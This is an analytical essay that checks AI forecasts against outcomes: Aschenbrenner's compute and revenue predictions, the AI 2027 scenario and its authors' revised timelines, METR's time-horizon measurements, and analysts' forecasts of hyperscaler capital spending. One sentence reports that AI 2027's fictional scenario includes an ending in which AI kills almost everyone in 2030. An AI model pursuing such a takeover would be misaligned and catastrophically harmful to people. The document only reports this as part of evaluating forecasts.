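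There are now sites as large as Situational Awareness predicted, in the year it predicted. But SpaceXAI, Anthropic and the software company Cursor all use Colossus 2, so it probably doesn't work as one training cluster. The largest set of chips that has trained a single model is probably still smaller than forecast.

The forecast of AI's total power use is harder to check. The predicted figure, 5% of American electricity production, is an average of about 24 GW. Epoch AI puts worldwide use at "tens of gigawatts", which fits the forecast but is too vague to test it.

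The revenue forecast did worst. Aschenbrenner noticed that OpenAI's run rate had doubled from $1 billion to $2 billion between August 2023 and February 2024. He extended this to $10 billion in early 2025 and then, for a company such as Google or Microsoft, to $100 billion by mid-2026. Doubling every six months from $2 billion actually takes until December 2026:

log₂(100 / 2) × 6 months ≈ 34 months

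The audit found that Microsoft had passed $10 billion on time, but that AI revenue was growing more slowly than Aschenbrenner had predicted. *How did Leopold do?* (2026), a forum post that reviews the essays' predictions, put the highest figure in March 2026 at $60 billion. In August, Reuters cited a source who said that Anthropic had passed $65 billion by the end of July. Anthropic isn't one of the established technology companies he had in mind, but even compared with its figure, his prediction was too high by a factor of about 1.5, an error of −0.19 orders of magnitude. At the growth rate he predicted, that is a delay of only about four months.

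*How did Leopold do?* found that investment and algorithms were ahead of Aschenbrenner's predictions, and that he had been wrong to expect freely available models to fall behind. An AI model did the analysis. The person who posted it wrote the prompts and worked on the presentation, Anthropic's Claude checked the claims, and Google's Gemini criticised the results. The post is a useful guide to what Aschenbrenner predicted, but its grades deserve less trust than measurements such as Epoch AI's.

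### Why another trend line gives a much smaller cluster in 2030

Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, collected data on about 500 systems and projected the trends since 2019 forward to June 2030. They expect the hardware for the largest system to cost $200 billion then, and a building for it would add about $90 billion.

| 2030 | Aschenbrenner | Pilz and colleagues | Ratio |
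|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power, in H100-equivalents | 100 million | 20 million | 5 |
| Power | 100 GW | 9 GW | 11 |
| Cost | $1 trillion or more | $290 billion | 3.4 or more |

The two forecasts start from almost the same place. In March 2025 the largest known system, Musk's first Colossus, had 200,000 H100-equivalents, and Aschenbrenner's trend gives 195,000 for that month. After that, his compute grows by a factor of 3.16 a year and theirs by 2.5. Over the next five and a quarter years, that difference becomes

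(3.16 / 2.5)^5.25 ≈ 3.4

Rounding accounts for the rest of the factor of five. The gap in power is wider because Aschenbrenner assumes that each unit of computing will need as much electricity in 2030 as in 2022. Pilz and colleagues found that the leading systems had become 34% more efficient each year, and their 2030 system needs only 0.45 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. The gap in cost is narrower because his price per H100-equivalent, about $10,000, is lower than the $14,500 their figures imply.

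Neither growth rate is obviously wrong. Pilz and colleagues measured the ten largest systems at any time, including government machines, and companies' systems alone grew by a factor of 2.7 a year. Epoch AI found that the record for computing power at one site has grown by a factor of 3.3 a year since August 2024. Allowing for errors in the data, its researchers put the rate between 2.3 and 5.1, a range that includes both forecasts.

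| | Pilz and colleagues | Aschenbrenner | Epoch AI's estimate for the largest site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026, H100-equivalents | 500,000 | 1 million | 1.11 million |
| 2026, power | 0.6 GW | 1 GW | 1.04 GW |
| 2028, H100-equivalents | 3 million | 10 million | 3.7 million planned |
| 2028, power | 2 GW | 10 GW | 2.3 GW planned |

Aschenbrenner has been more accurate so far, but the construction plans for 2028 are much closer to the slower forecast. Companies can build a large data centre in under two years, so a site that nobody has started could still open by the end of 2028, but one more than four times as powerful as anything now planned seems unlikely.

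His 2030 cluster also depends on computing getting cheaper faster than it has so far. Colossus 2 cost about $32,000 per H100-equivalent, compared with $50,000 in his estimate for GPT-4's cluster. At $32,000 each, 100 million H100-equivalents would cost $3.2 trillion. To bring the total down to $1 trillion, the price would have to fall by more than two-thirds in four years, after falling by about a third in the previous four.

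Both forecasts treat electricity as the main obstacle. Aschenbrenner argues that American natural gas could supply 100 GW, with about 1,200 new wells and $100 billion of power plants. Pilz and colleagues doubt that a developer could easily get even 9 GW at one site and expect training runs to spread across several locations. If that happens, the size of the largest site will no longer show how much compute goes into the largest model.

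### What correct spending figures imply about the AGI date

Aschenbrenner was roughly right about how much companies would invest and how large their data centres would become. This only partly supports the compute part of his argument, because companies also use the chips to serve customers. The audit's June 2025 estimates put several OpenAI and Anthropic models up to half an order of magnitude below his trend for training compute, and xAI's Grok 3 about a third of an order of magnitude above it. Most developers don't publish these figures, so the estimates are uncertain.

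His forecast of algorithmic progress doesn't depend on his spending forecast, and it too was close. Epoch AI's estimate of 200% a year is 0.48 orders of magnitude (OOM), almost exactly his rate. The audit's range was 0.4 to 0.8 OOM a year, but it spread the gains since GPT-4 over 15 months when 27 had passed. Correcting this gives about 0.24 to 0.44 OOM a year, somewhat below his trend.

None of this tests the step from effective compute to AGI, because the same data centres could pay for themselves without AGI. Suppose that spending had a 90% chance of staying on course if Aschenbrenner is right about AGI, and a 60% chance if he is wrong. The spending seen so far is then 1.5 times as likely if he is right, so someone who had given AGI by 2027 a 20% chance should raise it to 27%. A collapse in spending would have been much stronger evidence against him, because it was four times as likely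 if he is wrong.

The $100 billion cluster may also arrive too late to test his forecast of AGI by 2027. Epoch AI projects that Colossus 2 will have cost $58 billion by early 2027. The largest site now planned, Microsoft's in Wisconsin, would cost about $86 billion at the same price per megawatt, and Microsoft should finish it in 2028. AGI by 2027 would therefore have to come from a smaller cluster, which he allows for by writing "or less". If AGI doesn't come by then, he could reasonably reply that developers never had the cluster he thought they might need.

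The abilities of AI systems are better evidence about the date. Aschenbrenner expects a system that can work independently for weeks by the end of 2027. In March 2026 *How did Leopold do?* found that AI had broadly met his expectations on benchmarks but that no such system existed yet. It left open whether his AGI date was right, but judged the date more credible than six months earlier because of progress in software engineering. Aschenbrenner's system would have to handle tasks several times as long as those of OpenAI's research intern, with far less supervision, and developers have a little over a year left to build it.

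## AI 2027 and its authors' revisions

Aschenbrenner's argument was weakest in its step from effective compute to what AI can do. In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published *AI 2027*, which supported that step with measurements of the tasks AI can complete. Their scenario also has AI taking over AI research in 2027. They have since graded their own predictions and revised their forecasts four times.

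Kokotajlo worked at OpenAI until 2024 and then founded the AI Futures Project to write the scenario. He had already published a forecast for 2021 to 2026, which Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* describes as mostly right. One exception was a predicted rise in AI-generated propaganda that didn't happen. Scott Alexander, who wrote that post, also helped to write AI 2027, so he is not a neutral judge.

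The scenario follows a fictional company called OpenBrain. In 2025 its AI agents are impressive but unreliable. By early 2026 they make its software research 1.5 times as fast as it would be without them, and in early 2027 they can do all of its coding. Each generation of AI then builds the next one faster, and within about a year OpenBrain has superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best humans at every cognitive task. In one of the story's two endings, AI kills almost everyone in 2030. In the other, the company slows down for a few months and keeps control of its AI.

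### How the scenario came to be set in 2027

The 2027 date came before most of the calculations. Co-author Eli Lifland says in episode 50 of AXRP, an AI safety podcast, that work began in early 2024, when Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2027. Kokotajlo thought AI was already very good at most things except long projects, and that a few more orders of magnitude of training on those might be enough. He also couldn't find a benchmark that would still be hard for AI after 2027.

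METR released its chart of task lengths shortly before AI 2027 was published, and moving the story to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of rewriting. Lifland says the numerical forecasts published with the story mainly explained the authors' reasoning, so the date depended on them less than a reader might assume.

Those forecasts had two steps. The first extended METR's trend until AI could do the work of a company's software engineers, which the authors called a superhuman coder. Lifland thought this could plausibly happen by 2026 or early 2027. The second estimated how much AI would then speed up AI research, allowing for discoveries becoming harder to make. With some plausible settings, AGI followed within months or a year. The two steps are connected because if a superhuman coder requires little compute, AGI probably requires little more.

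By the time the scenario came out, Kokotajlo's own median had slipped to 2028, and 2027 was only his single most likely year. Lifland's median for AGI was around 2031. FutureSearch, which co-authored the superhuman coder forecast, says in its *AI 2027* that it put less probability on an early date than the AI Futures team did. If 2027 passes without AGI, that will count against Kokotajlo more than against his colleagues.

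### What METR measures

METR gives AI models software tasks and records or estimates how long each would take a skilled person. Models complete nearly all the very short tasks and fewer of the long ones. METR fits an S-shaped curve to the results, which has this form:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, b is how steeply the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. The 80% horizon, which the Forecasting Research Institute asked about, is shorter.

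The times come from people who finished the task. Daniel Filan, the host of the AXRP podcast, who worked at METR when he recorded the episode, points out the odd result that if only one person in 10,000 could do a task, and that person took an hour, it would count as a one-hour task.

METR's estimate of how quickly AI time horizons double depends heavily on the starting year. *Time Horizon 1.1*, its January 2026 update, gives a doubling time of about 196 days when measured from 2019, 131 days from 2023 and 89 days from 2024. Over two years, a horizon that doubles every 196 days grows 13-fold, while one that doubles every 89 days grows almost 300-fold. In March METR corrected its method, which lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

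METR also says that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. To find the task length at which a model succeeds 50% of the time, METR needs tasks of about that length, including some that the model fails. If the model passes most of the longest tasks, they are too short to locate that point. METR therefore reported only "at least 16 hours" for the Mythos preview in May 2026. A typical path matching the scenario's pace has an 80% horizon of about three working weeks, or 120 hours, by the end of 2026. The preview's 80% horizon was 3.1 hours, so the horizon would have to double about every six weeks from May to reach that level, and METR could not confirm this with its current tasks.

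### A curve that reaches infinity

The forecast could reach 2027 because it gave a lot of weight to superexponential growth, in which each doubling of the horizon takes less time than the one before. If every doubling takes 90% as long as the last, the horizon becomes infinite after ten times the length of the first doubling. The table uses a starting horizon of 3 hours, a first doubling of four months, and a working year of 2,000 hours.

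| Each doubling takes | Months to a one-year horizon | Months to a 100-year horizon |
|---|---|---|
| As long as the last | 38 | 64 |
| 99% as long as the last | 36 | 60 |
| 90% as long as the last | 25 | 33 |

In the last row, it hardly matters how long a horizon the coder needs, because the curve passes every possible requirement at almost the same time. The date then depends mainly on the 90%, which nobody can measure well from a few years of data. (The authors' model counts effective compute rather than months, but the mathematics is the same.)

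Lifland defends the shape of the curve by arguing that some future AI will beat the best humans at tasks of every length, which would make its horizon infinite. He also thinks that someone who can carry out a 100-year project needs few new skills for a 500-year one, whereas going from one-minute to five-minute tasks requires many. But he admits that setting the curve's shape is one of the method's two biggest limitations, along with wide disagreement about how capable a coder must be.

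These are good reasons to expect faster growth eventually, but they don't show when it will start. Lifland says his belief hardly depends on past data, and that he set the parameter mostly from his own sense of how hard each step would be. His theory also implies that success rates should start to fall less steeply as tasks get longer, but he acknowledges that this may not be happening yet.

Superexponential growth had a 45% weight in the first model. Lifland now gives it about 90%, with a wide range for how strong the effect is.

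### The predictions for 2025 and 2026

The scenario's numbers are easier to test than its curves. Most of the 2025 results below come from the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026).

| Measure | Scenario | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's annualised revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| First $500 billion valuation of an AI developer | June 2025 | October 2025 |
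| SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Largest training run | 10^27 FLOP, then 10^28 | Probably none much larger than GPT-4.5's, from early 2025 |
| Leading developer's annualised revenue, 2026 | $55 billion | Over $65 billion by the end of July |
| Leading developer's valuation, 2026 | $2.5 trillion | About $1.4 trillion sought by OpenAI in September |

The entry on training runs is very uncertain. In the scenario, AI also makes software research 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026.

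In February 2026 the authors expressed each result as a pace, where 100% means that events moved as fast as the scenario predicted. For example, OpenAI was worth $300 billion when the scenario came out. The scenario allowed two months for a developer to reach $500 billion, and OpenAI took six, a pace of about a third. On SWE-bench Verified, the scenario predicted a gain of 13 percentage points and the best model gained 2.5, a pace of about a fifth. Faulty tests may explain part of that shortfall, since OpenAI later found that at least 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems had tests that rejected correct solutions.

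The authors' overall figure was roughly 65%, but it depends on how the predictions are combined. Averaging by category gave 58% to 66%, while weighting every prediction equally gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The authors preferred categories because seven of the 15 predictions concerned compute, and they were much less sure what AI could do with a given amount of compute. That reason is sensible, but the overall figure is still uncertain by at least ten percentage points either way.

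In August the AI Futures Project estimated that AI was progressing at 70% to 90% of the pace in AI 2027, with 75% as a working figure. Revenue had grown quickly, but part of the rise from the earlier 65% probably came from a change in method. The new estimate left out the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the one for SWE-bench Verified, which had missed by a wide margin.

Second Thoughts, a blog about AI, objects that the average hides the most important result. By the authors' own estimate, the speed-up from AI was only 17% of what they had predicted, and the whole scenario depends on that speed-up. One of the authors replied that revenue had since exceeded the scenario's figures. Revenue is evidence that customers find AI useful, but only indirect evidence of how much AI helps researchers. Much of the shortfall arose because the authors had lowered their starting estimate of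 how much AI was helping researchers in early 2025.

### Turning a pace into a date

The scenario puts the automation of coding at about the start of 2027, 21 months after publication. Dividing by the pace gives the new wait:

at 65%: 21 / 0.65 ≈ 32 months, or December 2027

at 75%: 21 / 0.75 = 28 months, or August 2027

AI 2027 places superintelligence at the end of 2027. If progress continues at a constant 65% of the scenario's pace, superintelligence would arrive in mid-2029. In February the authors expected growth in compute and research staff to slow, and after allowing for this they estimated that the period from automated coding to superintelligence would run from mid-2028 to mid-2030.

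The choice between 65% and 75% changes the forecast date for automated coding by only four months. The choice of measure matters far more, since automated coding would arrive around 2035 if everything moved at the 17% pace of the research speed-up.

### How the medians moved

| Revision | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028, for AGI | 2030, for a superhuman coder |
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
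| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | 2027, for a superhuman AI researcher | 2027, for a superhuman AI researcher |

The three middle rows are for an "automated coder", an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. This is slightly easier to achieve than the superhuman coder, and replacing all human researchers is harder than both.

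In December 2025, the AI 2027 team introduced a new model and a new milestone together, so the change in its dates can't be attributed to new evidence alone. Lifland's date moved about two years later, even though the new milestone was easier and should have brought it forward. Kokotajlo did cite evidence, writing that progress seemed somewhat slower than in the scenario, as Antena 3 reported in *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*. He added that the team's dates had been later than 2027 from the start.

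The April 2026 revision was based more on evidence. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) cites METR's revised measurements and results for new models, including Anthropic's Opus 4.6. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the 80% horizon an automated coder would need, from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

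A plain exponential from 1.5 hours, the best 80% horizon in April, shows roughly how much each change mattered to Kokotajlo's date:

three-year horizon, doubling every 5.5 months: 66 months

three-year horizon, doubling every 4 months: 48 months

one-year horizon, doubling every 4 months: 42 months

The faster trend accounts for 18 of the 24 months saved. The lower requirement accounts for the other six, and it is a judgement rather than a measurement. These waits are longer than Kokotajlo's because growth can also speed up in his model.

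In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) mainly changed the forecasting method. It no longer relied only on time horizons, and added forecasts based on revenue and on how much AI speeds up programmers. It also made clear that its dates now assumed development as fast as technically possible. Brendan Halstead gave his first median, January 2029.

They gave the programmers' speed-up the most weight. If AI makes programmers u times as fast, the method assumes that u − 1 doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo started from a speed-up of 2, a doubling time of five months and a requirement of 20:

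5 × log₂((20 − 1) / (2 − 1)) ≈ 21 months, or May 2028

Kokotajlo's final date was six months earlier, because the full model includes further acceleration and he also gave weight to other evidence. The answer is very sensitive to the present speed-up. His rough lower bound for the speed-up, from a METR study, is 1.04, which gives spring 2030. An Anthropic staff survey puts it at 4, which gives September 2027 with the same doubling time.

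The doubling time also rests on weak data, largely two Anthropic surveys with answers of 1.25 and 4. The first figure was a median among some of the heaviest users of the company's coding tool, and the second was a geometric mean from a later survey, so some of the growth may come from the change in sample and type of average.

Kokotajlo was struck that forecasts based on time horizons, revenue and speed-ups gave nearly the same date, and he took this as a reason for more confidence. But the same people chose the settings for all three. The AI Futures Project admits that they may have unconsciously favoured the dates they already believed, though they tried to choose the settings before looking at the results. Agreement between forecasters who hadn't seen each other's numbers would be better evidence.

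### METR's report on Anthropic

The largest revision followed a METR investigation inside Anthropic. METR estimated that the company was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. In November Lifland and colleagues calculated from this that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast, which put reality five months ahead of the scenario. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

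Their August model had given less than a 4% chance of such a speed-up by November, even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive of the three. They updated the forecast by keeping the model and discarding every simulated future that didn't match the new estimate. In the futures left, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. That date is shaky because fewer than 4% of the original futures remained, and those may share unusual settings. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028 and support the new forecast better. The authors looked for the reason their model had failed but reached no firm conclusion.

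Outsiders can't fully check the report either. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis of what might hold progress back. He accepts the direction of the update but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He argues in *Quickly, There's No Time* that many people should have changed their forecasts months earlier, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been reporting the same acceleration.

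Other company data suggest slower progress. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares the forecasts with figures on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI, and finds that AI can handle much shorter tasks in real work than on METR's tests. The length of task that AI could complete 80% of the time inside OpenAI grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than the scenario or METR's trend implied. Naam attributes the gap to METR's tests, which need tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong, while real work is messier.

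That is strong evidence against reading METR's horizons as the length of job an AI can take over. It is weaker evidence against the November forecast, which relies mainly on the pace of progress at Anthropic, which has published less of this data. AI could speed up research by doing many short tasks quickly. But to replace every human researcher, it would also have to complete long, messy projects, and if Naam's figures are typical, 2027 looks too early for that.

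### Whether frequent revision is a fault

In 19 months, Lifland's median forecast moved from 2030 to 2032 and then to 2027. Other forecasters are also unsteady. In the comments on *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, one forecaster placed his estimate between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's, then checked his numbers and found it was close to Lifland's.

Revisions are a fault only if they are larger than the evidence justifies. In August, Lifland gave a 10% chance of an automated coder by June 2027 and a 50% chance by January 2030. A straight line between those points gives about 18% by the end of 2027. By November, he thought a harder milestone was likely by the end of 2027. Moving from 18% to 50% requires evidence at least 4.6 times as likely if the early date is right as if it is wrong. A detailed look inside a leading company could provide evidence that strong, although METR's range of 1.3 to 3 includes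 both modest and enormous changes.

His August range was also wide enough to allow for the change, with a 10% chance of a date after October 2070. One reader asked whether another year of data should narrow such ranges. The AI Futures Project answered that it should on average, but that evidence against early dates could widen them, because compute and research staff are likely to grow more slowly later.

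The AI 2027 forecasters deserve more trust than their model. Its dates depend on recent growth rates, so a few months of fast or slow progress can move them by more than a year, as the change in doubling time did in April. The forecasters publish each revision with its reasons, so readers can see these shifts and check the forecasts much more easily than Anthropic's, which gave a date without probabilities or milestones. But their latest median is a poor basis for a plan that works only if AI arrives in that year.

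## Analysts' forecasts of capital spending by the large technology companies

Forecasts of capital spending are much easier to check than forecasts of when AI will automate research, because listed companies report their spending every quarter. The bank and brokerage analysts who forecast this spending don't need a view on AGI. Their forecasts mostly cover the hyperscalers, the few companies that run very large cloud data centres. The group always includes Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft, and some forecasters add Oracle.

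### How analysts arrive at a consensus

An analyst who follows a company keeps a spreadsheet model of its accounts, with capital spending as one of the lines. Data companies collect these models from many banks and average each line to get the consensus estimate. S&P Global's *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), for instance, takes its consensus from a dataset of analysts' full working models. The consensus for the group is the sum of the averages for each company.

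Analysts can't see how many chips a company has ordered, so they rely on its guidance, the amount management says it expects to spend. When management raises its guidance, analysts raise their estimates. Barton, in *Underestimating the AI Capex Cycle*, describes them as catching up after each company update. During the autumn 2025 round of quarterly results, the consensus estimate of 2026 capital spending rose from $465 billion to $527 billion, according to Goldman Sachs' *Why AI Companies May Invest More than $500 Billion in 2026* (2025). If all the estimates start from the same guidance, averaging them can't remove an error in that guidance.

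### Forecasts and outcomes from 2024 to 2026

Goldman Sachs found that analysts' consensus forecasts at the start of both 2024 and 2025 implied that capital spending would grow by about 20% that year, but it grew by more than 50% both times. For 2026, analysts at Wells Fargo put the January consensus at 34%, Edwards (2026) reported in *The $600 billion wave of AI ‘capex’ growth boosting stocks*. The table applies these rates to the previous year's spending by Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft, so that it covers the same companies every year.

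| Year | Spent the year before | Growth in early consensus | Implied forecast | Outcome | Outcome divided by forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $155 billion | 20% | $186 billion | $251 billion | 1.35 |
| 2025 | $251 billion | 20% | $301 billion | $413 billion | 1.37 |
| 2026 (incomplete) | $413 billion | 34% | $553 billion | $720–740 billion, from guidance | 1.30–1.34 |

The implied forecasts are approximate because the banks' growth rates may include Oracle. The figures for 2023 and 2024 come from Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX* (2025), which includes equipment that companies pay for over its useful life (finance leases). The lower figure of $224 billion for 2024, used above to check Aschenbrenner's forecast, probably excludes these leases.

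According to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), the four companies' capital spending was over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, and over $515 billion in the first nine months. They would meet their guidance by spending another $205 billion to $225 billion in the fourth quarter, about as much as in the third, but they may well spend more. Amazon had spent $175.7 billion by the end of September, according to *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım*, and expected to spend about $220 billion for the year. That leaves about $44 billion for the fourth quarter, compared with the $79 billion it spent in the third. If Amazon spends $79 billion again and the other three companies meet their guidance, the group's total will be about $35 billion above its guidance.

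The early forecasts were too low by 0.12 to 0.14 OOM each year. Spending has been growing by about two-thirds a year, so this error equals roughly seven months of growth. The error is about half the size of Cotra's on AI companies' revenue. But three errors of nearly the same size in the same direction suggest a bias, which analysts could correct by raising their estimates.

Earlier forecasts were further off. Barton's figures imply that at the start of 2025 analysts expected spending of about $314 billion in 2026. If his group of companies is similar to these four, spending will be 2.3 times that, an error of 0.37 OOM. Individual banks did no better. In October 2025, JPMorgan expected growth of 30% in 2026, according to Fortune (2025), but the four companies are heading for about 77%.

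In January 2026, Bank of America forecast that the large technology companies' capital spending would total $641 billion that year, and Goldman Sachs forecast $539 billion. Bank of America's total is closer to the outcome because it started from a larger figure for 2025. Both banks assumed that spending would grow by 36%, so Bank of America's forecast of growth was no more accurate.

### How far the estimates for 2027 have moved

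In August 2026, Barron's compared more than a decade of analysts' estimates of capital spending at five companies. The consensus for fiscal 2027 had risen by an average of 183% since the first estimates, compared with an average revision of 33% over the past decade. The increases were 266% for Alphabet, 262% for Oracle, 162% for Meta, 147% for Amazon and 78% for Microsoft. Microsoft's increase may be the smallest partly because its fiscal 2027 began in July 2026 and so covers less of the later growth.

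Alphabet's estimate went from $82 billion to $301 billion:

301 / 82 ≈ 3.7, or 0.56 OOM

Alphabet's spending roughly doubled in 2026, and at that rate it would take nearly two years to grow by a factor of 3.7. The company spent about $81 billion in the first half of 2026, nearly as much as the first estimate for all of 2027. The $301 billion is also a forecast, so the factor of 3.7 measures how much analysts revised their estimate. If Alphabet spends only $200 billion in 2027, about the same as in 2026, the first estimate will still have been too low by a factor of 2.4.

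### Why the early estimates were too low

One explanation is that companies give conservative guidance. In their first guidance for 2026, the four companies planned to spend at least $640 billion, a total that includes Fitzgerald's own estimate for Microsoft. By October they planned $720 billion to $740 billion. This splits the error for 2026 into two nearly equal parts:

from the January consensus to the first guidance: 640 / 553 ≈ 1.16

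from the first guidance to the latest: 730 / 640 ≈ 1.14

Conservative guidance explains only about half of the error. Managers have some reason to start with low guidance, since Alphabet's shares fell 7% the day after it raised its spending range in July. Analysts had also expected less spending than the companies were about to announce.

Rivalry between the companies may explain some of the rest. Wells Fargo's analysts call it "an AI arms race". If Microsoft adds capacity, Amazon risks losing customers unless it does the same. An analyst who models Amazon alone can easily miss this. Andy Jassy, the head of Amazon, told investors that it would be more convenient to spread the spending over 25 years, but that this was a "once in a lifetime opportunity".

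Companies also say that they can't build fast enough. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) quotes Amy Hood, Microsoft's finance chief, as saying in October, "We still have demand that exceeds supply." The claim is credible because revenue at Google's cloud business had more than doubled in a year, but part of the demand comes from AI developers that the cloud companies have invested in.

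Supply shortages can also keep spending below forecasts. Microsoft spent $45.2 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 11% less than the $50.67 billion analysts expected, according to ynet's *אלפבית פספסה התחזיות לרבעון ושרפה מזומנים בקצב גבוה*. Microsoft blamed outside suppliers for delivering capacity late and lowered its guidance for the year by $5 billion.

### How much of the increase is price

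The remaining explanation is that the same equipment now costs more. In the spring of 2026, the market research firm TrendForce reported that Microsoft expected to spend $190 billion, about $25 billion (13%) of it because of higher component prices, according to Evertiq's *AI boom pushes hyperscaler CapEx towards USD 830 billion in 2026*.

If higher prices also made up 13% of spending at all four companies, they would account for about $96 billion of the $730 billion expected for 2026. The remaining $634 billion would be only 1.15 times the January consensus, so about half of the analysts' error for 2026 would have come from not foreseeing component prices. The true share may be smaller, because the January estimates probably included some of the price rise and Microsoft may not be typical.

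TrendForce's forecast of October 2026 separates the number of servers from their value. 聯合新聞網's *研調：2027年 CSP 資本支出總額破1.5兆美元 AI 伺服器產值年增90%*, an article from a Taiwanese news site, reports that TrendForce expects shipments of AI servers to grow by about 36% in 2027, while their value grows from $479 billion to nearly $920 billion:

growth in value: 920 / 479 ≈ 1.92

growth in value per server: 1.92 / 1.36 ≈ 1.41

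The average AI server would therefore cost 41% more. Inflation accounts for only part of the increase, because customers are also moving to systems that fill a whole rack and do more computing. The capacity that companies add will probably grow by more than 36%, but how much more can't be calculated from these figures.

In the same forecast, TrendForce raised its growth rate for capex in 2027 from 50% to 60%, for nine American and Chinese companies. It gave three reasons:

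- Whole servers will cost more.
- Shortages are pushing up the price of components.
- Some suppliers want customers to pay in advance to secure deliveries.

The revision adds about $96 billion to the 2027 total, and none of the reasons involves more computing capacity. Paying in advance only moves spending to an earlier year.

TrendForce's estimates of spending on memory chips are less convincing. *Memory Prices Soar; DRAM and NAND Flash to Account for 68%* (2026) put memory at 47% of nine large cloud companies' capex in 2026 and 68% in 2027. On TrendForce's own growth rates, 68% would be about $940 billion. But its October figures imply that all servers sold worldwide in 2027 will be worth about $1.14 trillion. Memory for the nine companies would cost more than four-fifths of that total, which leaves too little for processors.

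Memory prices may also stop rising. In late November, TrendForce expected prices for DRAM, a computer's working memory, to level off in the second half of 2027. It expected prices for flash storage to fall, because Chinese cloud companies had cut their orders while suppliers were expanding, according to 聯合新聞網's *中系 CSP 需求下修壓抑價格展望 2027年記憶體產值增速放緩*. If so, companies could spend less than forecast and still get as much computing.

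Higher prices are bad news for forecasts that depend on computing getting much cheaper, such as Aschenbrenner's trillion-dollar cluster.

### Forecasts for 2027 to 2030

In January 2026, Goldman Sachs forecast that capital spending by the large technology companies would be $629 billion in 2027. By June, the consensus forecast for that year was $920 billion, according to 龙 in *AI弹药远远还没耗尽！高盛预计2027年科技巨头资本开支规模达1.4万亿美元*. 聯合新聞網's *高盛預測 雲端大咖將放緩AI支出* reported that by September the consensus was $1.1 trillion and Goldman Sachs had raised its own forecast to $1.2 trillion.

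Later forecasts for 2027 range from about $1 trillion to $1.66 trillion, mostly because forecasters count different companies. The investment bank Jefferies gives the consensus for the usual four (金融界, *杰富瑞：四大科技巨头2027年资本开支一致预期达1.04万亿美元*, 2026). The rating agency Moody's also counts Oracle and CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips (Key4biz, *Big Tech, la corsa all'AI vale oltre 1.000 miliardi nel 2027*). The Swiss bank UBS forecasts AI capital spending more broadly, and five companies make up 80% of its total (Asianet Newsable, *UBS Raises AI Spending Forecast To $1.4 Trillion In 2027*). Morgan Stanley includes specialised data-centre operators (*2 Konzerne zahlen über 40 Prozent*, 2026).

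| Forecaster | What the total covers | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jefferies (consensus) | Four companies | $1.04 trillion | – |
| Moody's | Five companies and CoreWeave | Over $1 trillion | – |
| Goldman Sachs | Five companies | $1.2 trillion | $1.4 trillion |
| UBS | AI capex in aggregate | $1.4 trillion | $1.5 trillion |
| TrendForce | Nine companies, four of them Chinese | Over $1.5 trillion | – |
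| Morgan Stanley | Large cloud companies and specialised operators | $1.66 trillion | – |

For the five companies alone, the consensus forecast and Goldman Sachs's differ by only about 10%, but early consensus forecasts have been off by about 35% in each of the past three years. The gap between the two forecasts is therefore a poor measure of how uncertain the total is.

A few forecasters expect much less. Saxena (2026), in *Capex to Consume Nearly All Hyperscaler Operating Cash Flow in 2026*, reports one analyst's estimate that the usual four companies will spend $1.8 trillion through 2028. If that total starts with 2026, spending would fall by more than a quarter after that year, to an average of about $535 billion a year in 2027 and 2028. Christopher Wood of Jefferies also thinks spending may peak in 2026, or at least pause.

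Goldman Sachs expects growth in the companies' capital spending to slow from about 100% in 2026 to 54% in 2027 and 12% in 2028. According to Al Bayan, the bank's reasons are that capital spending now exceeds the cash from the companies' operations, so they need to borrow or sell shares; that electricity, labour and memory chips are in short supply; and that data-centre construction faces restrictions. These limits are serious, but Goldman Sachs also expected a slowdown in January, when it forecast growth of only 17% in 2027. Its forecast of the amount spent that year has since nearly doubled.

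The consensus forecast is almost flat from 2027 to 2030. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* gives $1.1 trillion for 2027, $1.2 trillion for 2028, $1.1 trillion for 2029 and $1.2 trillion for 2030. Its figures for 2026 to 2030 total about $5.4 trillion, close to the $5.3 trillion that S&P Global gives for five companies, so both probably cover the same group. Analysts may have good reasons to expect a plateau, or they may not have tried to forecast that far ahead, as Alphabet's first estimate for 2027 suggests.

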